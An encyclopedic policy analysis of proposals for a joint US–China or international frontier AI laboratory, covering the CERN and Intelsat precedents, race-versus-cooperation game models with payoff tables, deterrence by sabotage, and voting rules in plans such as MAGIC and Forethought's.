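# Proposals for a shared US–China or international frontier AI laboratory

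## What the proposals ask for and what "CERN for AI" means

A joint US–China AI laboratory is a proposed organisation in which the two countries, alone or with others, would develop the most advanced artificial intelligence together instead of racing each other. No such laboratory exists. The idea comes from academics, think tanks and a few people in the AI industry, and is usually called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. People use the name for quite different plans, many of which exclude China and some of which do not involve building advanced models at all.

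Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a developer produces by processing huge amounts of data on specialised chips. The computing power used for this is called training compute. Running the finished model takes inference compute, which can come from chips in another country with a different owner. Weights are easy to copy, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it. Algorithmic know-how, the methods and practical knowledge behind the training, is a separate asset. Much of it is knowledge that engineers carry with them, so a company can lose it to a competitor even if its weights remain secure. Two countries could pool any of chips, weights, know-how, staff and money, and the proposals differ considerably in which of these they would share.

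As of December 2026, American companies lead in frontier AI, as they did two years earlier. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The lag is hard to measure more exactly, partly because the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. In late 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, judged in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the West had a big but shrinking advantage in computing power and that China was close behind in algorithms and engineering skill.

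### The laboratory in Geneva

Twelve European states founded CERN. According to Årrestad in *CERN 70*, they signed its convention in the summer of 1953, and it formally began on 29 September 1954. Its public history starts in December 1949, when a French official read out a proposal by the physicist Louis de Broglie at a conference in Lausanne. Konrad Seifert, who has pieced together the negotiations and calls his account a patchwork of inferences, gives most of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi. Amaldi had turned down a chair in Chicago because of the secrecy around American physics, and wanted a large European machine with no military involvement. The American physicist Isidor Rabi brought a resolution on regional laboratories to UNESCO in June 1950, and Amaldi and a colleague then spent years persuading governments one by one. Ratification came nearly five years after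 the Lausanne speech, even though no weapon or product was at stake.

CERN's convention limits it to pure and fundamental research, bars work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results. According to Swissinfo, its founders put it in Switzerland to keep it neutral and open to scientists from abroad. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to its institutional design. A treaty gives it legitimacy and binds members to pay over decades. All its money is public, and no single company or government controls it. Each member sends one scientific and one political delegate to the governing council. Staff and machines are in one place, and visiting scientists eventually take what they have learned home.

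A frontier AI laboratory could copy CERN's treaty, its long-term funding and perhaps its council, but CERN's other features would transfer badly. Publication is the clearest example, since publishing a frontier model's weights would give the model to everyone with enough chips to run it. Visiting scientists would also be a problem, because what Hoos and Irgens describe as knowledge transfer would, between rivals, be a leak of algorithmic know-how. And CERN has little to sell, whereas private companies own today's frontier models and depend on them for revenue.

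CERN's military rule is the hardest to carry over to an AI laboratory. In Seifert's reading, American officials liked the plan for CERN partly because it had no test reactors, and they expected it to occupy Europe's physicists, help American science and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. CERN's founders shared the part of nuclear science that governments feared least. A frontier model can't be divided this way, because the same weights that help a biologist can help plan a cyberattack. A joint laboratory would therefore have to share the technology its members fear.

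CERN brought recent enemies together by including West Germany, a defeated country that the United States was rebuilding. According to Seifert, the Americans wanted West Germany in, although neither the French nor the Nordic planners had meant to include it. The Soviet Union, then the United States' rival, was not a founding member. Neither the United States nor China is a member state now, although scientists from both work on CERN's experiments.

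### Four meanings of one label

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). He was thinking mainly of medicine. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, Marcus recalled in 2023 that he had argued some problems are too complex for any single laboratory and not lucrative enough for companies like Google and Facebook. The label originally meant a public institution that would act as a counterweight to the companies by doing research they neglect, and it would not need to train the largest models. GCSP lists a Swiss initiative, the International Computation and AI Network, among the projects that have drawn on the analogy.

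By 2023 Marcus and others were using the phrase for AI safety. Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, observed that no single global institution promoted or researched safer AI, and described growing interest in an international research coalition on CERN's scale. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain to set up a laboratory called Sentinel. According to an excerpt in *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, it would start by working on good practice inside the top AI companies and aim to become the "brain" of an international regulator. An institute of this sort studies and tests frontier models. It needs access to them and very good security, but it can succeed without building the best one.

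In Brussels, "CERN for AI" has mostly meant industrial policy. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers now called CAIRNE, has campaigned for a large public laboratory since 2018. Its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure. The network had in mind a central institute for up to 800 researchers, but Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* reported that some colleagues preferred a distributed network. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does.

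The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has done the most to turn that into a plan. Its *How the "CERN for AI" idea could become Europe's path* (2024) sketched one hub for talent and between one and five for computing, with room for like-minded countries outside the EU. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) added tiers of membership, a legal form under EU law and a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. The think tank bases its case for concentration on how the leading companies succeeded. It argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined huge computing infrastructure with dense clusters of researchers, and that even DeepSeek, the Chinese company famous for its efficiency, needed infrastructure worth billions.

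The Commission has funded something different. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reported that von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025, with €20 billion of EU money in a €200 billion total that includes industry and other sources. The Commission describes the resulting "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, as akin to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, reply that supercomputers and research grants lack CERN's treaty, independence and single site. They are right about the institutional facts, though they also have a stake in the argument because their own proposal lost out.

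The European plans all aim to catch up with the United States and China. If Europe trained its own frontier models while everyone else carried on, the world would have one more competitor. Whether or not that would be good for Europe, it would not bring the two leading countries into a shared project.

The remaining meaning is a joint project to build frontier models, the only one of the four under which the United States and China would share a frontier laboratory. People switch between the four meanings without saying so. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label "CERN for AI". In a 2023 student project, Darryl Wright found it unclear whether some of the proposals were intended to advance AI safety or AI capabilities. He also warned that the comparison with CERN could make people think they know how to build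 such an institution when they don't.

### Proposals to build the frontier together

The strictest version, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), dates from 2023 and would be the world's only advanced AI facility. *We can prevent AI disaster* quotes its backers as wanting to make high-risk development illegal for anyone else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at essentially all mental work.) The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a related design in which all frontier training runs would take place in one international facility, overseen by a separate monitoring agency. Countries would have to verifiably commit to safe computing practices before they could build up large stocks of chips.

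The best-known supporter of the idea is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would favour a pause on bigger models if every other company agreed to one. "I think so," Hassabis replied, and described an old dream, which *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces from Robert Wright's newsletter. As AGI came close, the world's best scientists would work through the final steps together in an international equivalent of CERN. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what the technology is for. Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

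Wright commented that this is easy to say because nobody expects all the competitors to agree. That seems fair, since Hassabis named no member states and didn't say who would own the results or what would happen to a country that stayed outside. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that six months later he made a proposal for the nearer term, an AI standards body, which can exist while the companies go on competing. The Davos remarks are good evidence that a leading figure in the industry finds a shared laboratory attractive in principle, but weak evidence that any company is preparing to join one.

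Brundage offers far more detail, while saying plainly that the plan may not be the right one. It has four steps:

1. Companies and governments design highly secure chips and data centres together, and build them.
2. They pool safety research, let competitors attack-test each other's models, and agree on the conditions under which they will go further.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and algorithmic know-how to take AI well beyond human level.
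4. They spread the benefits, through remote access to the strongest models and through weaker or distilled ones. (Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.)

The steps would overlap in practice. Their order reflects a worry that if the members pooled their capabilities first, somebody reckless would probably steal the result.

Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging AI projects. First, experts in AI security and safety are scattered, so the best security engineer in the world helps only one project, and perhaps not the one with the most dangerous model. Second, when several companies are nearly level, none can stop to fix a safety problem without falling behind, but a single project far ahead of everyone else could.

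Brundage would have the United States lead from the start, with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would join early because the chip supply chain runs through them; the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce advanced chips. The EU would have some kind of partnership. China would join later, though Brundage thinks the question "can't be postponed for too long", given China's strength in AI and Taiwan's place in chip production. Members would build up their commitments in small, reciprocal steps. For example, one company would contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would do the same, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so that nobody has to take one large risk. Pledges could also become binding only once enough others have signed.

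The plan would not initially ban rival projects. Countries that stayed out might have no legal duty to stop, and members would monitor them through ordinary intelligence gathering. Less capable models would not be covered. Two large questions remain open in the proposal. One is how to handle military uses, which Brundage considers among the hardest parts, and the other is how anyone would make money from the results.

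China is a weak point in the argument about time. Brundage concedes that a project can slow down only for as long as outsiders need to catch up. If the best Chinese models are some months behind and China stays outside, a laboratory that merged the whole Western alliance would start with that many months to spare. Brundage answers that the lead would grow because the project would take in ideas from around the world and let few out. This would require limiting what staff know about each other's work, which Brundage admits may not be achievable. If it isn't, the time to slow down would depend on an advantage in chips, which was already shrinking in 2024, or on including China.

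The table compares the main proposals by who would be a member, what members would share, and whether anyone else could keep building frontier models.

| Proposal | Members | What they pool | Ban on other frontier development? | China included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, in *We can prevent AI disaster* | One international organisation | All high-risk research and development | Yes | By implication, since the ban is worldwide |
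| Future of Life Institute | An international project, beside a monitoring agency | Frontier training runs, in one facility | In effect, with limits on chips for countries that make no safety commitment | In principle |
| Hassabis, in *Hassabis on the future of AI* | Scientists from around the world; no states named | Talent, for the last steps to AGI | None proposed; would back a pause if all others did | By implication, since "the whole world" must agree |
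| Brundage | United States first, then close allies and chip-making countries, eventually all | Security and safety work, later computing power, engineers and know-how | Not at first | Yes, at a later stage |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU states in tiers, with like-minded partners | Money, talent and computing power | No | No |
| CAIRNE, in Hoos and Irgens | EU states and like-minded countries | Public money and researchers, on one site | No | No |
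| InvestAI, in Research Professional News | EU and industry | Money for data centres | No | No |

Of the plans in the table, only Brundage's specifies a place for China, and it would have China join last. Other designs begin with allies. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a public-private partnership of American allies, with access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining. The research group Forethought models a US-led project on the satellite consortium Intelsat, and a blueprint for middle powers would include neither the United States nor China. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib instead propose a laboratory with the United States and China as partners from the beginning.

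## The argument that a joint laboratory would end the race

Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they start from the premise that AI may soon be the most important military and economic technology in the world. They argue that even a government that cares only about its own country should prefer sharing it to racing for it.

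Supporters of a joint laboratory start from the danger of losing the race to build advanced AI. They argue that the technology might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead big enough to dominate every other country. The loser could face annihilation if a war broke out. There would be a danger of war even before anyone had won, because a country that saw itself falling behind might attack while it still could.

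The likelihood of such an attack is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

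Two countries that fear a race could agree to stop building AI. Goldstein and Salib think they would give up too much by doing so. Nuclear disarmament frees money for schools and hospitals, whereas the AI models that matter for war would also cure diseases and create enormous wealth. This is a good argument against giving up AI, but a weaker one against a limit on its capabilities, because both countries would keep the benefits of everything below the limit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence alone and concludes that it can serve a state's self-interest if the state thinks losing control would be harmful enough.

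Sharing AI models seems to require a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development. The United States could give China a copy of a model's weights and still have its own. If the leader always shared, the laggard would catch up at once and neither country could win the race. But a bare promise to share isn't credible, because either government could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two countries to jointly run a laboratory that stays ahead of every other developer. As long as it does, each government knows it has access to the best model.

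The argument depends on the joint laboratory staying ahead of other AI projects. If it were second best, both countries would have a good model, but neither could be sure that the other hadn't built a better one, for instance in a secret national project.

### What the two countries would share

The laboratory would begin as a merger of a leading American and a leading Chinese developer. Goldstein and Salib suggest OpenAI and DeepSeek, and call the result "OpenSeek". It would offer the highest pay in the field, and both governments would direct their AI investments into it until it had the most computing power in the world. Researchers from the two countries would learn from each other's ideas, which the companies now try to prevent. Goldstein and Salib had also suggested an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control, and equal shares of the profits through tax in *DeepSeek Points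 Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), an essay published the month before.

The laboratory would train one base model and then fine-tune two versions of it, one for American politics and values and the other for Chinese ones. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Separate versions might make the arrangement easier to accept, but they weaken the guarantee of parity, because two governments that start from the same base model could end up with military versions of very different quality if one has better data or engineers.

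The most ambitious term is a roughly equal split of inference compute. Goldstein and Salib point out that shared weights aren't enough, because the best model in the world is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise expect national power to depend on both how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

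But the claim that sharing requires little sacrifice is weaker for chips. The United States could give China a copy of a model's weights and keep its own, but it can't use a chip while China is using it. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. An equal split of computing power would require the United States to give up the advantage it values most, either by sending China chips that US export controls now restrict or by leaving some of its own unused.

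Goldstein and Salib leave open which chips the split would cover. If it covered only the laboratory's own machines, it wouldn't produce parity, because American companies could run the shared model in their other data centres and the United States would still have far more copies running. If it covered every AI chip in both countries, the two governments would have to ration computing power across their whole economies, under one of the most intrusive economic agreements that rivals have ever made.

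### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, parity 60 and losing 0. A catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, is worth 0 to both countries. Its probability is 0.3 if they race and 0.1 if they build together.

The joint project is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54 to each side. In a race, a country that has a chance *p* of winning if no catastrophe happens can expect 0.7 × *p* × 100, or 70*p*. Two evenly matched countries can expect 35 each, so both do much better by joining. If one country has an 80% chance of winning, it can expect 56 from racing and the laggard can expect 14. The leader then slightly prefers to race, while the laggard would gain 40 by joining. Racing is better for the leader when its chance of winning is above about 77%, the point at which 70*p* equals 54.

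The table gives the break-even point when the assumptions change. A lower figure means a smaller lead is enough to make racing worthwhile.

| Assumption | Joint project is worth | Leader races if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 54 | 77% |
| Catastrophe risk in a race is 0.15 | 54 | 64% |
| Catastrophe risk in a race is 0.4 | 54 | 90% |
| Catastrophe risk in the joint project is also 0.3 | 42 | 60% |
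| Parity is worth 40 | 36 | 51% |
| Parity is worth 80 | 72 | Never, since even a certain winner gets only 70 |
| Losing is worth 30 | 54 | 67% |
| Losing is worth 30 and winning only 80 | 54 | 94% |
| Catastrophe is worth −100 | 44 | Never, since even a certain winner gets only 40 |

Nobody has good estimates for the inputs that matter most. Roussel and colleagues assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. They admit that such figures are very uncertain. If the example uses 15% for the race and keeps 10% for the joint project, a leader needs only a 64% chance of winning to prefer the race.

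Doubts about whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage can strengthen or weaken the case for racing. If losing is survivable, for example because nuclear weapons still deter the winner, the break-even chance of winning falls to 67%. But the same weapons would also make winning less valuable. With winning worth 80 and losing worth 30, a leader should race only if it is almost certain to win.

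The example probably makes racing look too attractive in one respect, because it treats human extinction as no worse than defeat by a rival. Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be worse than defeat. If catastrophe scores below −80 in the example, no lead is large enough to justify a race.

Comparing expected values also leaves out risk. The leader with an 80% chance of winning has a 44% chance of ending with nothing, through defeat or catastrophe, compared with 10% in the joint project. A cautious government might well give up two points of expected value to reduce that risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having all of them. They add that countries can make such a bargain only before the race is decided, because the winner would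 have no reason to share.

The two sides could also reach a deal when the leader would rather race, because the joint project produces 108 points in total and the race produces 70, whoever is ahead. A laggard that expects 14 points from racing could offer the leader somewhat more than half of the joint project's benefits and still be far better off. The obvious thing to offer is inference compute, but a laggard that gives away too much of it may lose the parity it joined to get.

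### Why a close race is hard to stop

Goldstein and Salib think the case for cooperation is strongest when the two countries are level. In their March essay, they imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot. Someone who starts half a mile from the finish, with an opponent still at the beginning, might reasonably run, but two people who start together should call the race off. They add that some races have "momentum", meaning that each gain in lead is worth more than the last. A country far ahead in such a race has good reason to speed up, but two level countries gain little from their first few steps, and each can cancel out the other's gains.

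Roussel and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how large an advantage the winner gains, how much harm losing control would do, and how uncertain the states are that superintelligence is possible. Racing is most tempting when they are nearly tied, because cutting corners on safety can then decide who wins.

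The two findings are compatible because they concern different choices. When the two sides are nearly level, an agreement that binds both is most valuable, and holding back alone is most dangerous. A close race therefore makes a deal more attractive but harder to keep. In another part of the model, a leader that fears catastrophe pauses while the laggard carries on, hoping to overtake. There, a joint laboratory would instead need to give the laggard a reason to stop.

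Whether the deal would hold depends on what each side gains by breaking it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1, because of the risks of war and loss of control, and the value of racing alone to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. If one country holds back, the other now gains nothing more by racing than by holding back too. They note that only the ranking of these numbers matters.

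Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does but race if the other races. If they are right, the two countries mainly lack confidence in each other, and a joint laboratory could provide much of that confidence. If the race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, membership alone won't stop a partner from cheating. The worked example gives some reason for worry, because a partner that cheats keeps its copy of the joint model if its secret project fails. If a secret project carries the same risk of catastrophe as an open race, it is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds about 43%, compared with 77% for racing openly.

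Developers might restrain themselves without a shared laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two developers who choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. The chance of a disaster that ruins both grows as the more advanced model gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern. When it is high, the leader eventually pauses and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can be stable.

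Fudenberg and Koh had companies in mind but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They find that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities for a while, because one that cheats can then build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Openness about unreleased models could therefore provide some of the restraint that a joint laboratory is meant to provide, without either country handing over weights or chips.

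### The case for keeping a lead

The footrace story contains the most obvious objection to the proposal. Goldstein and Salib concede that a runner who is far enough ahead may be right to run. They wrote when DeepSeek had just shaken American confidence, though even then they doubted that China had caught up. The best Chinese models are still some months behind, so the United States would give up a real advantage by joining a shared laboratory. No one knows whether a few months' lead amounts to a 60% or a 90% chance of winning, and that probability determines whether the United States is above or below the break-even point.

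Many Americans in the industry would also object to the value of 60 for parity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, give up part of it for safety if necessary, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed an "entente" in which allied countries would scale up quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer the economic benefits of AI to authoritarian states that became democracies. In a later essay, reported by Semafor, he wrote that democracies must outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

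On this view, the leader in the race would forgo a victory by sharing a laboratory. It would also give a one-party state the best available tools for surveillance, repression and war, and pay for half of them. Someone who values parity with such a state at 40 should want the leader to race if its odds of winning are better than even.

There is also an argument for waiting. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described two possible futures for 2028. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its controls on chips and cloud computing and cracks down on distillation, and the American lead grows to between 12 and 24 months. In the second, it doesn't, and Chinese developers come close to parity. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in the first outcome. The logic is still sound, because a country that expects its chances of winning to improve from 70% to 85% would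 be foolish to settle for half today.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that even a long lead may not bring dominance. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's models but not one that is a single generation behind. A rival can also close the gap by stealing weights, distilling the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be able to keep out a determined state. If they are right, the leader would give up less than it thinks by joining a shared laboratory.

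Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner's plan for using an American lead. He assumed that China would not interfere while the United States built superintelligence, and would then accept American terms or lose a war in which American losses were acceptable. He also assumed that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, which they doubt. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States. These are good reasons to place less value on winning the race, but they give much weaker support to the claim that sharing everything with Beijing is better than keeping a modest lead and negotiating about safety.

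China's government may not be racing, although both camps tend to assume that China is. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity more than to a nuclear weapon. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious, and Roussel and colleagues mention an Alibaba plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If the government isn't racing, there is less of a race for a joint laboratory to end. But Beijing could start racing if it came to believe that Washington was racing for dominance.

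### Faster development and self-improving AI

A joint project would not necessarily be safer. Goldstein and Salib argue that racing countries underinvest in safety because each fears falling behind, and that a shared laboratory could take more care. But they also want that laboratory to have the best researchers, the most chips, both countries' ideas and two governments' money, all of which would speed up progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced model is ahead of safety research, regardless of who owns it. By that measure, merging two developers helps only if the merged developer moves more slowly than the faster of the two would have alone.

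The speed of AI development matters because safety work takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation before the next replaces it. Legislation and treaties are even harder to speed up than safety research.

A possible reply is Brundage's argument that a project far enough ahead can stop without being overtaken. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the laboratory always be the best. Goldstein and Salib don't propose to ban other developers, so a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would still have to stay ahead of Anthropic, Google and the remaining Chinese companies. If it slowed down for safety, one of them could overtake it, and parity would no longer be guaranteed. The laboratory could be cautious and stay ahead only if the two governments also restrained its competitors, which would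 take a much bigger agreement than a merger.

Parity would also be harder to maintain if AI began to improve itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. If two countries began with identical weights, the one that put more chips or better ideas into its own research could soon have a better model and use it to widen the gap. A yearly check that both had equal computing power might come too late.

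A sceptical leader could represent this in the example as a 30% chance that parity breaks down and their country loses. The joint project would then be worth about 38 to that country, and racing would be the better choice at a 54% chance of winning.

Defenders of the laboratory can answer that self-improvement threatens every arrangement, and that separate national projects would start further apart and know less about each other. Very fast self-improvement would also make any government less likely to stay in control, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, so the country that got there first might not really win. These replies weaken the case for racing more than they strengthen the case for this laboratory. If both governments feared recursive self-improvement, they might do better to agree not to start it.

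### Deterrence as a rival answer

Hendrycks and colleagues propose stopping the race with threats. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and use missiles as a last resort. Because every country would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe AI powers are already in roughly this position, since data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

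*Superintelligence Strategy* says little about a joint laboratory. It treats an international "CERN for AI" as a less-cited form of monopoly. Its comment that policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence concerns only the idea's popularity. Its main objection to a monopoly is that China would not wait for the United States to finish, which is a much weaker objection to a project that China helps to run.

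Deterrence has advantages over a merger. Neither country would have to share weights, chips or know-how, or trust the other's intentions. Deterrence could also start without a treaty, and it might slow AI development, which a joint laboratory would not necessarily do.

The weakness of deterrence is that carrying out a failed threat could start a war. Goldstein and Salib note that experts disagree about whether one country could disable another's AI without starting a full-scale war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to stop them. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way there. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the huge data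 centres that make easy targets. By then the two countries would need some other arrangement.

The two approaches could work together. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to push countries towards inspections, and they mention joint off-switches as a way to make the standoff more stable. In the worked example, if sabotage cut the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 70%, the value of racing would fall to 49, below the joint project's 54. A credible Chinese threat of sabotage might therefore do more than any argument about shared benefits to interest Washington in a joint laboratory, though it would also give the Americans a reason to harden their data centres and keep racing.

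## Who would hold the votes, the data centres and the off switch

Two governments that decided to build AI together would have to agree on who controls the laboratory and how to settle disputes. They would also need some reason to expect the country hosting the data centres to respect the result. The most detailed proposals differ on nearly all of these points. MAGIC would give a single world institution control of frontier AI, Forethought would give the United States a majority of the votes, and Goldstein and Salib would divide control equally between the United States and China.

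### A world monopoly without a voting rule

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose enforcing MAGIC's monopoly by limiting the computing power anyone else may use to train a model. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training), which they thought suited the frontier models of the time. Member states would make cloud-computing companies refuse larger training runs, and would withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. They imagine the United States and China championing the treaty together, with every other country free to join. Many states could take part in the moratorium and share the benefits while a small, vetted group did the most sensitive research.

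Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how MAGIC's members would vote, but they would require it to prove that stronger models were safe before building them. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones, and if it couldn't prove that stronger ones were safe, it would stop building and wait. A disagreement about safety would therefore lead to a pause by default, and the moratorium would keep competitors from overtaking MAGIC during the pause.

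Someone would still have to judge the proof. *Taking control* (2023), a later paper that restates the plan, promises "democratic oversight" and leaves the judgement to world leaders and AI experts. Neither paper provides a way to settle a disagreement between the American and Chinese experts.

Hausenloy and colleagues openly set aside political feasibility and the laws needed to enforce the ban. They think national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries could come first and lead to a treaty. MAGIC is best read as a description of where the world might end up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer, related proposal in the form of a draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training to halt dangerous development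 until it can proceed safely.

### The satellite precedent

The voting rules in Forethought's proposal come from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone. But the Kennedy administration wanted a victory in the space race and a system that served developing countries, and it didn't want the telephone company AT&T to own it. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. Members paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to their expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

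The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave the United States 61% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision and block any other. On fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, the United States also needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes. On some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. A united Europe could therefore delay a launch for two months but couldn't stop it. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, which left the United States with at least 50.6%.

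Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) identifies several features of Intelsat worth copying. The leading country accepted limits on its power, and its allies accepted a junior role because they had some say and a promise of better terms later. Negotiations took two years, members made most decisions unanimously, and the satellite network reached every inhabited continent by 1969.

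The better terms came in 1973, when a permanent agreement capped any one member at 40% of the votes. The agreement's *Article IX*, which Japan's space agency JAXA reproduces, also let a measure pass if all but three board members supported it, however few votes its supporters held. The United States could no longer block such a measure without three other board members.

But Intelsat is a poor precedent for working with a rival. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. American officials supported Intelsat partly because it would help them compete with Moscow for influence in developing countries. Forethought also acknowledges that AGI will matter far more militarily than communications satellites did, which makes it harder to share.

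### What 52% of the votes would buy

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes.

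The founders would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept that. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, backed an American-led body that would include China, though he meant a body to govern AI rather than a laboratory to build it.

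A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company develops the AI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy it, when to release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

The founders' 67% is a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a major decision. If China bought the entire 23% stake on sale, and every country with part of the reserved 10% voted with it, they would together have 33% and still lose. China could block a major decision only if at least one founder did not vote with the others. The founders could also amend the treaty after China had joined and take away rights China had paid for.

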